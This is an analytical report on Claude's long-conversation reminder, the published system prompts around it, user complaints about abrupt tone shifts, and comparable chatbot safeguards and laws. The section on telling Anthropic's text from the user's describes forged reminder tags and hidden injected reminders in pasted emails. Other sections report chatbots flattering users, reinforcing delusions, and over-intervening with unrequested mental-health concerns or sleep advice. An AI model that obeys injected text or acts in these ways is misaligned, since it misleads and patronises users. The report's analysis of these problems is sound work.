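Anthropic has described the trigger only in general terms. Its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) says that Claude may receive reminders because the user's message has triggered a classifier, a separate model that labels messages, or because "some other condition has been met". This description also covers other reminders, whose names, such as cyber_warning, ip_reminder and ethics_reminder, suggest that they respond to what a message is about.

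The name of the long-conversation reminder suggests that length triggers it, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. Length could also mean the number of turns, tokens or something else. Codependent AI's post says that the reminder follows either a length threshold or a classifier's flag, but the post may only be restating Anthropic's general sentence.

Besides the exact condition, Anthropic has not published:

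- the text of the reminder, or whether it differs between models
- the date on which it introduced the reminder, and the dates of any revisions
- whether the reminder appears once or with every message after the condition first holds
- whether old copies of the reminder stay in the conversation that Claude reads on later turns.

If Claude received the reminder on every turn and all the copies stayed in the conversation, ten turns would add more than 5,000 words of identical instructions. If the software removed each copy after use, Claude would later read its own replies without the reminder that had prompted them.

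The published system prompts are incomplete as well. Anthropic's pages now consist of an index and a separate page for each model. According to the index, also called *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which developers use to build their own products on Claude.

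Willison ran into the same limit when he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a feature that its published prompt did not mention. The model replied that further blocks of instructions are added after the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one agrees with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. An instruction missing from a published prompt may therefore still have reached the model.

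### The extracted text, instruction by instruction

The extracted text has eight paragraphs. A chatbot can invent text when a user asks for its hidden instructions, so the copy needs to be checked against something Anthropic has published. The August system prompt for Opus 4.1 contains all eight paragraphs, and seven are identical. The match shows that Anthropic wrote the words, but not that the copy is complete. It's also possible that the model had the same paragraphs in its system prompt and confused them with the reminder.

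The first paragraph concerns wellbeing. Claude should not encourage self-destructive behaviour such as addiction, unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise, or harsh self-criticism, even if the user asks. In ambiguous cases, it should try to ensure that the person is happy and approaching things in a healthy way. The August prompt differs from the eight paragraphs only by adding a sentence here that forbids content that is not in the person's best interests.

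Three short paragraphs deal with style. Claude should not open a reply by calling a question or idea good, fascinating or anything else positive. It should avoid emojis unless the user asks for them or has just used one. It should also avoid putting actions such as "smiles" between asterisks, a habit from online roleplay, unless the user wants that style.

The longest paragraph requires Claude to evaluate theories, claims and ideas critically. When an idea is dubious or impossible to verify, Claude should point out the flaws respectfully and put accuracy ahead of agreeableness. Much of the paragraph is about metaphor. If a user discusses a religious text or psychoanalytic theory, for example, Claude should make clear which statements are literal claims and which are figurative. Claude should criticize kindly and present the criticism as its own opinion.

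The sixth paragraph covers signs that someone may unknowingly be experiencing mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of contact with reality. Claude should avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs, share its concerns openly and, if appropriate, suggest talking to a professional or someone the person trusts. It should also watch for growing detachment from reality in conversations that began harmlessly. This is relevant to long conversations because someone who reads only the latest message could miss a gradual change.

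The next instruction is to give honest feedback even when the user hopes to hear something else, on the grounds that honesty often serves a person's long-term wellbeing better than approval. The final paragraph covers roleplay. Claude should keep track of whether it is playing a character, and step out of the role if the person's wellbeing requires it or if a long roleplay seems to have confused them about what Claude is.

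The paragraphs on critical evaluation, mental illness and candid feedback take up 325 of the 526 words, so the reminder is mostly aimed at a chatbot that has become too agreeable or begun to go along with a user's delusions. This fits the research on sycophancy in long interactions.

The reminder leaves out most of the August prompt, which was about five times as long. It does not cover weapons, malicious code or child safety. It also omits the rules on bullet points and reply length, although formatting is one of the things users most often see slipping. It does not repeat a paragraph on keeping to Claude's principles when a user presents a philosophical argument against them, which seems just as relevant to a long conversation as the rule on emojis. The other reminders may cover some of the missing subjects, but Anthropic has not published their texts either.

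An operator therefore can't treat this reminder as a test of repeating a whole system prompt. Even if the reminder worked perfectly and made Claude more candid late in a conversation, Claude could still start using bullet points against its instructions.

### How much of the reminder was really a repetition

For Opus 4.1, all of the extracted text repeated its system prompt. Other models had different system prompts. The table compares the extracted text with four published prompts, two of them for models released after Sonnet 4.5.

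| Instruction in the reminder | Words | Opus 4.1, Aug 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Opus 5, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't encourage self-destructive behaviour | 64 | Yes | Yes | Slightly reworded | Expanded |
| No praise at the start of a reply | 31 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Limited use of emojis | 36 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No actions between asterisks | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
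| Evaluate claims critically | 159 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Respond to signs of psychosis or mania | 78 | Yes | Yes | Reworded | Reworded |
| Give candid feedback | 88 | Yes | No | A clause on honest pushback | A clause on honest pushback |
| Leave roleplay when necessary | 50 | Yes | No | No | No |

Sonnet 4.5's published prompt contained four of the reminder's eight paragraphs. The other four contain 328 of the reminder's 526 words, or 62%. If Anthropic used the same text with this model, most of the reminder consisted of new instructions that arrived partway through the conversation.

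Anthropic may have revised the reminder whenever it revised its prompts, but the posted copy has no date to settle this. The missing paragraphs may also have been in the unpublished versions of the prompt. Or Anthropic may have dropped them from the prompt because it had trained the newer models to be candid without them. In that case, adding them back late in a conversation could make a model more critical than Anthropic intended, which might help explain complaints that Claude's tone changed abruptly.

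The difference matters when judging whether a reminder works. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 began several replies with praise, and no earlier instruction forbade it. Those replies would not be drift, so a reminder that stopped the praise would change Claude's behaviour without restoring anything. To measure whether a reminder restores earlier behaviour, an operator has to repeat an instruction that was in force from the start.

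In newer versions of the product, users can switch models during a conversation, according to the prompt dated 9 June 2026 in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). Some of the earlier replies may therefore come from a model with a different system prompt. A reply that looks like a lapse under the current instructions may have been correct under the earlier prompt, but it still serves as an example for the new model.

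### How Anthropic's description changed

Anthropic has rewritten its description of the reminder several times but has kept the basic instruction that Claude should follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

| Date of prompt | Model | Stated purpose of the reminder | What else was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Not mentioned | |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Claude "may forget its instructions" | Names the tags and says where the text appears |
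| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Same as in September | Lists five other reminders; adds a rule about imitations |
| 18 January 2026 | Opus 4.5 | To help Claude "remember its instructions" | The reminder joins the list of the other five |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | To help Claude "keep its instructions" | Shorter text; wider caution about tagged text |

In September 2025, the description of the reminder came at the end of the system prompt, after the information about the model's knowledge. By November, Anthropic had moved it to a section about reminders in general. The January version dropped the statement that Claude may forget its instructions and explained only the reminder's purpose.

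None of the descriptions indicates whether the reminder is meant to arrive before or after Claude starts to drift. The word "forget" suggests that something has already gone wrong and needs restoring, while "keep" sounds more like prevention. This difference is weak evidence, because Anthropic shortened many other parts of the prompt between January and June, and the change may be only editing.

The June wording reappears unchanged in the prompt of 24 July in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), in Anthropic's prompt of 1 September for Fable 5.1, and in the prompts of 30 October and 9 November in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, Anthropic had released the newer models Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but it was still telling Opus 5 about the reminder. Unlike Microsoft with its five-turn cap, Anthropic evidently did not treat the reminder as a temporary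 fix. However, the prompts establish only that Claude might receive a reminder, not how often Anthropic still sends one.

The instruction to follow the reminder only when relevant leaves much to the model's judgment. Some paragraphs already contain their own conditions. The one about psychosis applies only if Claude notices signs of it, and the one about roleplay is irrelevant to a conversation about a spreadsheet. It is harder to judge when the instruction to give candid feedback applies, since a user who shares a poem written for a friend's funeral may want help with one line and no general criticism.

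Letting Claude decide what is relevant avoids some absurd replies, but it also weakens the reminder in the cases where it should help most. Claude makes that decision after reading the same long conversation that may have caused it to drift. If it has spent 50 turns treating a user's theory as a great discovery, it may not recognise the theory as one of the dubious claims the reminder covers.

### Telling Anthropic's text from the user's

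Anthropic puts the reminder inside the user's message, where the user can type the same tags around any text. Claude therefore has to judge whether tagged text comes from Anthropic. The system prompt doesn't have this problem, because users of the Claude app can't write in it.

Claude may obey an imitation of the reminder, giving a user's words the operator's authority. It may also distrust a genuine reminder, or treat it as something the user wrote. The second mistake would confuse a user who never saw the reminder and found Claude responding to it.

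The September 2025 description mainly guarded against the second mistake. In it, Anthropic told Claude that Anthropic adds the text in these tags and that Claude should follow it if relevant. Anthropic did not warn Claude that a user could produce the same tags. A user could have tried typing a false reminder, though Claude's other rules would still have applied.

In the November prompt, Anthropic added a rule about imitation reminders. It promised never to send reminders that reduce Claude's restrictions or ask Claude to act against its values. Because users can add tagged text to their own messages, even text claiming to come from Anthropic, it told Claude to be cautious about such text if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values.

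This rule is useful because Claude often doesn't need to know who wrote the text. If a message ends with a tagged notice allowing Claude to write malware, Claude can reject it without investigating where it came from, because Anthropic has promised never to send such a notice. If the notice instead tells Claude to stop flattering the user, it makes little difference whether Anthropic or the user wrote it, since a user can ask for that too.

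The rule works less well when it is unclear whether an instruction tightens or loosens a restriction. For example, a tagged note might state that the user has been confirmed as an adult. The note looks like information, but it would remove a precaution, because Claude is supposed to keep a conversation suitable for young people if it suspects the user is a minor. An instruction to criticise more harshly is also ambiguous, because it tightens the rule against flattery while loosening the rule that Claude should be warm.

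A fake reminder can also cause trouble by adding restrictions. A user might paste in an email or web page where someone else has hidden a reminder telling Claude to refuse further help or treat the user as delusional. Because this text appears to make Claude more careful, the promise about loosening restrictions does not help Claude identify it as fake. Claude would have to recognise that treating a healthy person as ill conflicts with its values.

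The June 2026 prompt partly covers this case. Anthropic now tells Claude to be cautious about tagged content in the user's message in general, "especially" if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values. Previously, the caution applied only if there was such a conflict. The new wording is safer against imitations. Strictly speaking, though, it also covers genuine reminders, which arrive in the same place and in the same kind of tags, so Claude has to be wary of text that Anthropic tells it to follow in the same section of the prompt.

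Repeating the system prompt exactly could make this easier. Opus 4.1 could in principle have checked every sentence of the extracted text against its system prompt, so even a forged copy would have given it no new instruction. Sonnet 4.5 could have done this for only four of the eight paragraphs in its published prompt. Whether models make this comparison is unknown, but an operator who has to place reminders in the user's message has a good reason to repeat only instructions from the system prompt, word for word.

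## Complaints that Claude's tone changed abruptly

By September 2025, some users were complaining that Claude's manner had changed partway through a long conversation. They said Claude turned from warm to critical, treated healthy people as possibly ill, broke off roleplay, or started discussing the reminder instead of the user's topic. Most of Claude's users saw only the replies and had to guess what had changed, whereas Bing's users in 2023 could see the limit they objected to.

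The reminder could plausibly have caused all four problems. But few of the accounts include a date or a transcript, and chatbots also change their manner in conversations without a reminder.

### What users reported

The best-known complaint about lost warmth is Bernard Fitzgerald's article in UX Magazine, which describes Claude turning from a partner into a "hostile critic". Its main example is a user with expertise in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The user was developing a theory with Claude when the instruction to point out flaws in dubious ideas appeared in Claude's visible thinking. Reading the instruction upset the user, and Fitzgerald does not report what Claude said next. The article gives no name, date or transcript.

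In a later complaint, published by August 2026, a fiction writer at Android Authority said Claude was too pushy and opinionated and pointed to many recent Reddit threads about the same thing. The complaint was about Claude's general manner, not a change at a particular point in a conversation.

The claim that Claude raised mental-health concerns during ordinary work has the least support. Fitzgerald writes that people began to doubt their own thinking after seeing the instruction to watch for mania and psychosis. A reader commenting on the Substack version of the UX Magazine article objected that a company has "no right to pathologize me". Neither describes a specific conversation in which this happened, and there seems to be no public, dated first-hand account of one.

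Mary Vale, a co-founder of Codependent AI, has Claude play a companion called Simon. On 10 September 2025, she published an account of Claude interrupting this roleplay a few days earlier. At 3 a.m., while she was in a vulnerable state, Claude stopped playing Simon, treated her reliance on him as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. She returned the next morning and argued her case, and Claude apologised profusely. Her 2026 retelling quotes her original post but not the conversation itself.

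In the retelling, Vale also wrongly names the model as Sonnet 4.5, whose identifier is dated 29 September, almost three weeks after her first post. If she was using Opus 4.1, the system prompt already contained the paragraphs on psychosis and roleplay, so Claude could have broken character without any reminder.

The main evidence about conversations on the reminder itself comes from the anonymous user whom Fitzgerald quotes without giving a date. Fitzgerald adds that the reminder appeared several times while he was writing the article, once just after a discussion of the harm it does. If Anthropic was sending it repeatedly, that would help explain why users found it hard to return to their topic.

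Vale reports a similar case from October 2025, when Claude told her that an inserted instruction had described her as potentially malicious, and declined to follow it. The extracted text of the long-conversation reminder contains no such description. Claude was probably responding to a different warning or describing the text incorrectly.

### How the reminder could cause these changes

No published experiment has tested whether the reminder causes these effects. The explanations below are inferences from the extracted text and from research on other models.

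The reminder's timing alone could make a change in tone look abrupt. A system prompt influences Claude from the first reply, so the user never sees Claude behave without it, but the reminder arrives partway through the conversation. Suppose Claude has started most of its replies with "Great idea" for 40 turns. The reminder forbids such openings, so the next reply begins differently even if Claude still likes the idea. Because the reminder also includes an instruction to look for flaws, the same reply may contain the first serious criticism.

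A cool reply stands out more against Claude's earlier replies. Claude may then copy it in later replies, as one model tended to copy a single out-of-place reply in the experiments by Robinette and colleagues. In some models, the change of tone might therefore persist even if Anthropic removed the reminder after one turn.

The instruction to stay alert for signs of mental illness could lead Claude to reinterpret ordinary enthusiasm as an early symptom. Someone who has spent three hours on an exciting theory may write like someone in a manic episode. Codependent AI makes a similar point about companions, arguing that Claude can't easily distinguish a user who is losing touch with reality from one who is using a private symbolic language.

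The reminder's roleplay paragraph gives Claude a direct reason to step out of character. When Claude starts discussing the reminder, it has probably mistaken the text for part of the user's message.

### Other reasons a chatbot might change

Roleplay can also weaken without a reminder. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed models given a character to play. At the start, these models complied with more harmful requests than ordinary versions but also refused more harmless ones. As the conversations continued, they refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like the ordinary versions. In conversations centred on the character, they also refused more harmless requests, often outright, especially questions about public or fictional people.

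A user in the middle of a story could easily experience such a refusal as Claude suddenly dropping the character. The study reports averages, which rise smoothly even if each conversation changes in one step. Its findings therefore offer an alternative explanation for interrupted roleplay, but not for a reply that raises the possibility of psychosis.

People have made similar complaints about ChatGPT, which doesn't receive Anthropic's reminder. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examines how Reddit users reacted to new models. Its sample of posts about OpenAI includes complaints that safety updates were blocking conversations users had held safely for months, and that the product had become a generic chatbot. A user who notices Claude becoming colder may likewise be reacting to a new model or a revised system prompt.

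### The case for changing Claude's tone

The argument for the reminder starts with conversations in which a chatbot's agreement became dangerous. Longreads (2025) summarises the case of Allan Brooks, who spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the world's future depended. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, commented that chatbots can have difficulty recognising when a long conversation has become absurd and correcting course. Longreads published the summary on 13 August 2025, a few weeks before Vale's complaint.

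*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found experimentally that models tended to be more agreeable when given a user's conversation history. Participants used GPT-4.1 Mini in one continuous context, averaging 90 queries and 34,416 tokens each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this history, and had another model judge how flattering or overly agreeable the answers were.

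Part of the effect may come from length alone. MIT News reported in February 2026 that random text from synthetic conversations, which contained nothing about the user, made some models more agreeable. The largest increases came when a model had condensed information about the user into a profile. The effect did not appear in every case, and one researcher stressed that it depended on the context.

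Anthropic's own tests suggest that Claude seldom leaves this pattern without help. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it took real conversations with older Claude models, which users had shared as feedback, and had newer models continue them partway through. The newer model reads the older model's replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction.

| Model | Appropriate reply in conversations about mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm | Appropriate change of course in a broad set of possibly flattering conversations |
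|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 36% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.5 | 91% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 16.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | 37% |

Opus 4.5 may have failed the flattery test less than 90% of the time, because Anthropic did not select conversations in which Claude had behaved badly and some may have needed no correction. Even so, the company concluded that all three models had significant room for improvement. The same models had done well when another Claude model tested them in new conversations lasting dozens of exchanges, scoring 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for flattery and for encouraging delusions. A model that rarely starts flattering a user may still continue flattery that is already in the transcript.

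The best argument for accepting some abruptness is that Claude sometimes has to correct what it said earlier. If Claude has called a weak business plan brilliant for 40 turns, an honest assessment in turn 41 has to contradict that praise. A change too gentle to notice would probably leave the user believing that the plan was brilliant.

But Claude could correct its assessment and stay friendly by explaining the plan's weaknesses as warmly as it had praised its strengths. The reminder does ask for kindness. In practice, correcting a user and staying warm seem hard to combine. Anthropic attributes its results to a trade-off between warmth and flattery. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which probably explains that model's higher score, but found in testing that the pushback "can sometimes feel excessive to the user". Anthropic reduced this pushback in Opus 4.5, which then corrected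 course less often.

Anthropic could also make the change less abrupt by giving Claude some of the reminder's instructions from the first turn. Sonnet 4.5's published system prompt lacked the reminder's paragraphs on critical evaluation and candid feedback. If it had included them, Claude might have flattered users less before the reminder appeared, and its tone might then have changed less. Claude would still need some correction when it drifted.

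### Conversations in which nothing had gone wrong

The defence applies only to conversations that needed correcting, which seem to be a minority. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic studied 37,657 conversations in which people wanted advice about their lives. A classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier found flattery or excessive agreement in 9% of the conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality.

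In another study, Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might be disempowering people, for instance by encouraging dependence. It found no meaningful potential for this in the vast majority of the conversations.

Neither study isolates long conversations, where problems may be more common. Anthropic's system prompts also described the reminder by December 2025, so the results may include conversations that a reminder had already improved. Still, it would be surprising if most long conversations were harmful, because many people use them to edit documents or work through a technical problem.

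In such a session, Claude should ignore the paragraph on psychosis as irrelevant. Its friendly tone is more likely to change, because the ban on opening with praise applies even when nothing has gone wrong. If a user writes an excellent paragraph, Claude may no longer open by saying so. This harm is small, but it can happen without Claude misjudging anything, so it could affect many more people than a mistaken suggestion of mental illness.

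Vale's complaint is harder to classify. Conversations about relationships and spirituality have the highest rates of flattery, but they are also personal, so a sudden change of tone is likely to hurt. Vale believes that Claude misjudged her, but an outsider can't tell whether it did without the transcript. Claude's apology the next morning isn't enough evidence, because a chatbot that withdraws its concern when the user objects may have recognised a mistake or may just be agreeing with the user again.

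### How far the complaints can be trusted

People who disliked a change were more likely to write about it than people who didn't notice one or were glad of it. UX Magazine's article overstates its evidence when it describes a "systematic" breakdown of long conversations, since it quotes one user and gives no count. Android Authority asked its readers whether they had noticed Claude pushing back harder and received 631 votes, but the people who voted had chosen to open an article complaining about that.

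The study of Reddit posts comes closest to a systematic survey, but it covers reactions to model releases. No one seems to have counted complaints about the reminder or compared them with the number of people who received it.

Fitzgerald probably saw the reminder, or the same passages in a system prompt, because the four passages the article quotes match the extracted text. But the article also lists instructions that the extracted text doesn't contain, such as a rule that Claude must treat long engagement as "inherently suspicious". The extracted text repeatedly asks Claude to be kind or compassionate. Someone who reads the reminder as an accusation may see hostility in replies that would otherwise have seemed neutral.

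Users who can't see the reminder's text sometimes ask Claude about it, which introduces another source of error. Willison uses an OpenAI model to summarise changes to Claude's prompts, partly because their content might affect Claude's opinion of them. The same problem arises when Claude tells an annoyed user that the reminder is harmful, since it may be repeating the user's view.

Codependent AI claims in its 2026 post that Anthropic made the reminder much gentler after a petition in late 2025, and that certain words now trigger it. It relies on unspecified "public reporting" and a community interested in AI consciousness. Anthropic has published nothing to support either claim.

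Anthropic does not appear to have answered these complaints publicly, although it has answered others. In April 2026, it investigated reports that Claude's responses had got worse and traced them to three changes in its coding and work products. One change lowered the default level of reasoning to reduce delays. Anthropic's comments on excessive pushback come closest to a reply about tone, but they concern Haiku 4.5's training, not the reminder.

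Critics disagree about what Anthropic should do. Fitzgerald wants safety measures hidden from users, but also wants users to give explicit consent before Claude's behaviour changes. These demands conflict, because Anthropic can't obtain informed consent to a measure while hiding it. The Substack reader who objected to being pathologised rejected hidden measures, arguing that surveillance in the background is still surveillance. Hiding the reminder from Claude's visible thinking would spare some users an unpleasant surprise, but it would make the change of tone harder to understand.

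### Later changes to the wellbeing instructions

Since the first complaints, Anthropic has revised the parts of its system prompts that deal with mental health. The table gives the earliest known date for each wording, except in the last row. Anthropic may have used some of this wording earlier in unpublished prompts.

| Date of prompt | Model | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Reasonable disagreement with Claude is not detachment from reality; Claude should show consistent care throughout the conversation |
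| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | Claude should raise concerns kindly, without recounting or auditing the conversation or its own behaviour; it cannot diagnose anyone |
| 9 November 2026 | Opus 5 | Keeps all of these; Claude should also generally avoid quoting or paraphrasing the user's messages, which can seem rude |

The November 2025 sentence, from Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.5, addresses the risk that a user who keeps defending a theory after Claude has criticised it might seem increasingly detached from reality, when the two simply disagree. In the same prompt, Anthropic dropped the instruction to state concerns "explicitly" and without sugar-coating them, and told Claude only to raise them openly.

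The July 2026 wording, from Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, concerns how Claude changes course. Without it, Claude might tell a distressed user that it had been too agreeable for the last 30 messages and then go through them one by one, which could feel like an interrogation. But a user who isn't told what went wrong may find the new tone even more puzzling. The same prompt allows Claude to validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs, so it can stay warm while disagreeing. Anthropic's prompt of 9 November 2026 retains this too.

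These revisions would address some of the complaints, but the complaints may not have caused them. Anthropic was also testing new models, consulting mental-health experts and rewriting other parts of its prompts. It is also unclear whether Anthropic revised the reminder at the same time. If it was still sending the extracted text, Claude would have received the older instruction to express concerns without softening them just after the user's message, and the gentler wording much earlier in its context.

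Anthropic has also removed a passage about dependence from Claude's system prompt. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) shows that Fable 5's prompt told Claude not to foster over-reliance, ask people to keep talking or repeat that it was willing to continue. The passage is missing from the Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September 2026 and was already missing from Opus 5's prompt in July.

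Breunig offers two guesses about the reason: the passage may have made Claude end conversations abruptly, or it may have reduced how much people used the product. Anthropic has published no data that would show which guess is right. Opus 5 still has a narrower rule that Claude doesn't try to keep someone who is ready to leave.

### Claude tells users to go to sleep

A different complaint about Claude's concern for its users appeared in Fortune on 14 May 2026. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that, over the previous months, hundreds of Reddit users had described Claude advising them to sleep. Claude told one person to go to sleep three times in one night. It often gave another user the same advice at about 8:30 a.m. and suggested continuing "in the morning". Some people found the advice thoughtful and others found it annoying.

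Anthropic did not immediately reply to Fortune, but Sam McAllister, a member of its staff, had called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" on X. McAllister said Anthropic was aware of it and hoped to fix it in future models.

The experts Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted could only speculate about the cause. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating what people say in similar situations in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research company, thought that a hidden system prompt might be responsible, or that Claude might be using goodnight phrases to end a conversation when its context window was nearly full. The context window explanation resembles the behavior of Fable 5, which occasionally suggests a new session when shown a token countdown.

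Noqta (2026) attributed the advice to the long-conversation reminder, arguing that it repeats Claude's wellbeing instructions once a conversation passes a certain number of tokens. This is conjecture, and the available evidence is mostly against it. The extracted text of the reminder doesn't mention sleep, rest or the time of day. Its closest instruction is to try to ensure, in ambiguous cases, that the person is approaching things in a healthy way. Noqta also reports that Claude gave the advice after a brief afternoon coding session, which should have been too short to trigger the reminder. The same example counts against a nearly full context window as the cause.

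McAllister's comment also suggests that the habit came from training. Anthropic can edit a reminder or a system prompt at any time, so it could normally remove an unwanted instruction without waiting for a future model. The reminder might still strengthen the habit in long conversations. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare how often Claude gives the advice in the same conversations with and without the inserted text.

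## Other measures: break notices, ended chats and summaries

A reminder adds text to the conversation without changing the rest of it. Operators have also tried asking the user to take a break, ending the conversation, and replacing its history with a summary.

### Break notices in ChatGPT

ChatGPT began showing break notices on 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) includes a picture of one, a pop-up headed "Just checking in". Its text is "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The notices appear during "long sessions", which OpenAI did not define. The company planned to keep adjusting when and how the notices appear.

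The company presented the notices as a way to keep users in control of their time. In the same post it admitted that an update earlier in the year had made the model too agreeable, and that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A break notice doesn't correct either fault, because if the user clicks "Keep chatting", the model writes its next reply from the same text as before.

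Taking a break doesn't reduce drift if the user then returns to the same chat, because the model still reads the same messages, though the user may be calmer after a night's sleep. The user has to open a new chat, which the break notice doesn't suggest. Bing's prompt to start a new topic was cruder but did more to reduce drift, because the user couldn't continue without clearing the context.

If the notice appears when the user doesn't need a break, they can dismiss it with one click, which is a clear advantage over a cap. But they can dismiss it just as easily when they ought to stop, and someone absorbed in a conversation may be the least likely to heed it. OpenAI's post gives no figures on how many people stopped.

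### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but many messages later it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

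This differs slightly from neglecting a system prompt, because OpenAI trained the model to refer people to the hotline, so there may be no written instruction for newer messages to outweigh. A reminder could still help by putting the rule in writing, but OpenAI didn't propose one. It planned instead to make the safeguards hold up better in long conversations.

A new session would return the model to short exchanges, where it is most reliable. But it would also remove the user's earlier mention of suicide, so a worrying question might look harmless. OpenAI said it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

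OpenAI has since reported progress on both problems. According to The Decoder, it found an updated GPT-5 to be over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further training to notice warning signs that build up gradually. It also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. A separate model writes these notes, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

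In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post doesn't include starting figures. If these are relative increases in the share of safe responses, that share was at most 67% in suicide and self-harm cases before the update, because a 50% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. That is far below the 95% in the earlier report. The later tests were deliberately difficult, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but the 95% doesn't show that ChatGPT had solved the problem.

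Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the safety summaries. This suggests that false alarms had little effect on ordinary replies, which is harder to achieve with a cap. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, and they cover a few acute dangers, not whether ChatGPT keeps to a word limit or avoids flattery in a long session.

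### Notices and time limits in state law

New York and California require the operators of some chatbots to show users a notice every three hours during a conversation, though the two laws protect different groups of people. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog.

New York's *§ 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) covers users of any age. The operator of an AI companion must notify the user at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but it doesn't have to mention a break.

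The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice at least every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. The notice must remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. The bill does not require timed notices for adults, but an operator must tell any user that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled.

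The laws also define a companion differently. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers only systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for research, efficiency or technical assistance. A general assistant such as ChatGPT might therefore fall outside New York's notice rule, even when a user treats it as a friend.

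California has already replaced its rule with Senate Bill 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the three-hour notice and adds new duties, some of which start on 1 July 2027. The bill is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

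| Law | Who is covered | When the notice must appear | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 5 November 2025 | All users of AI companions | At the start, at most once a day; then at least every three hours | |
| California SB 243, from 1 January 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours | The notice must suggest a break |
| California SB 1119, from 1 July 2027 | Users under 18, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine ages | "Periodically during extended interactions" | By default, one hour per continuous session and two hours per day |

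The deletion has no start date of its own. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, which would leave six months when the state requires no timed notice for minors. Operators could keep the three-hour notice until July.

The new time limits are similar to a cap, but they limit the child's time on the product rather than the number of turns. A teenager who sends one message a minute could complete 60 turns in an hour, twice Bing Chat's highest limit in 2023. The law also doesn't require the conversation to reset when the hour is over. A 16-year-old may return to a stored conversation, so the model could read the same history the next day. Only a parent can change the limits, and only through an account linked to the child's.

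Another part of SB 1119 deals with drift more directly. An operator may turn on memory across conversations by default for users aged 16 or 17 only if it has controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures. These controls can include "limits on multiturn conversations". The law recognises that safeguards can weaken over time, but it leaves the operator to decide where to set a limit.

New York added its own protections for minors on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour, effective on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) leaves the existing three-hour notice in force. Its definition of a chatbot is much broader than the earlier law's and would probably include ChatGPT and Claude.

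The banned features include using information about a user's health, wellbeing or personal matters that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. Like a reset, this ban limits what the model can draw on. In a chat that lasts all weekend, an operator might have to remove personal details the user gave on Saturday from the model's input on Sunday, or find a reliable way to stop the model from using them.

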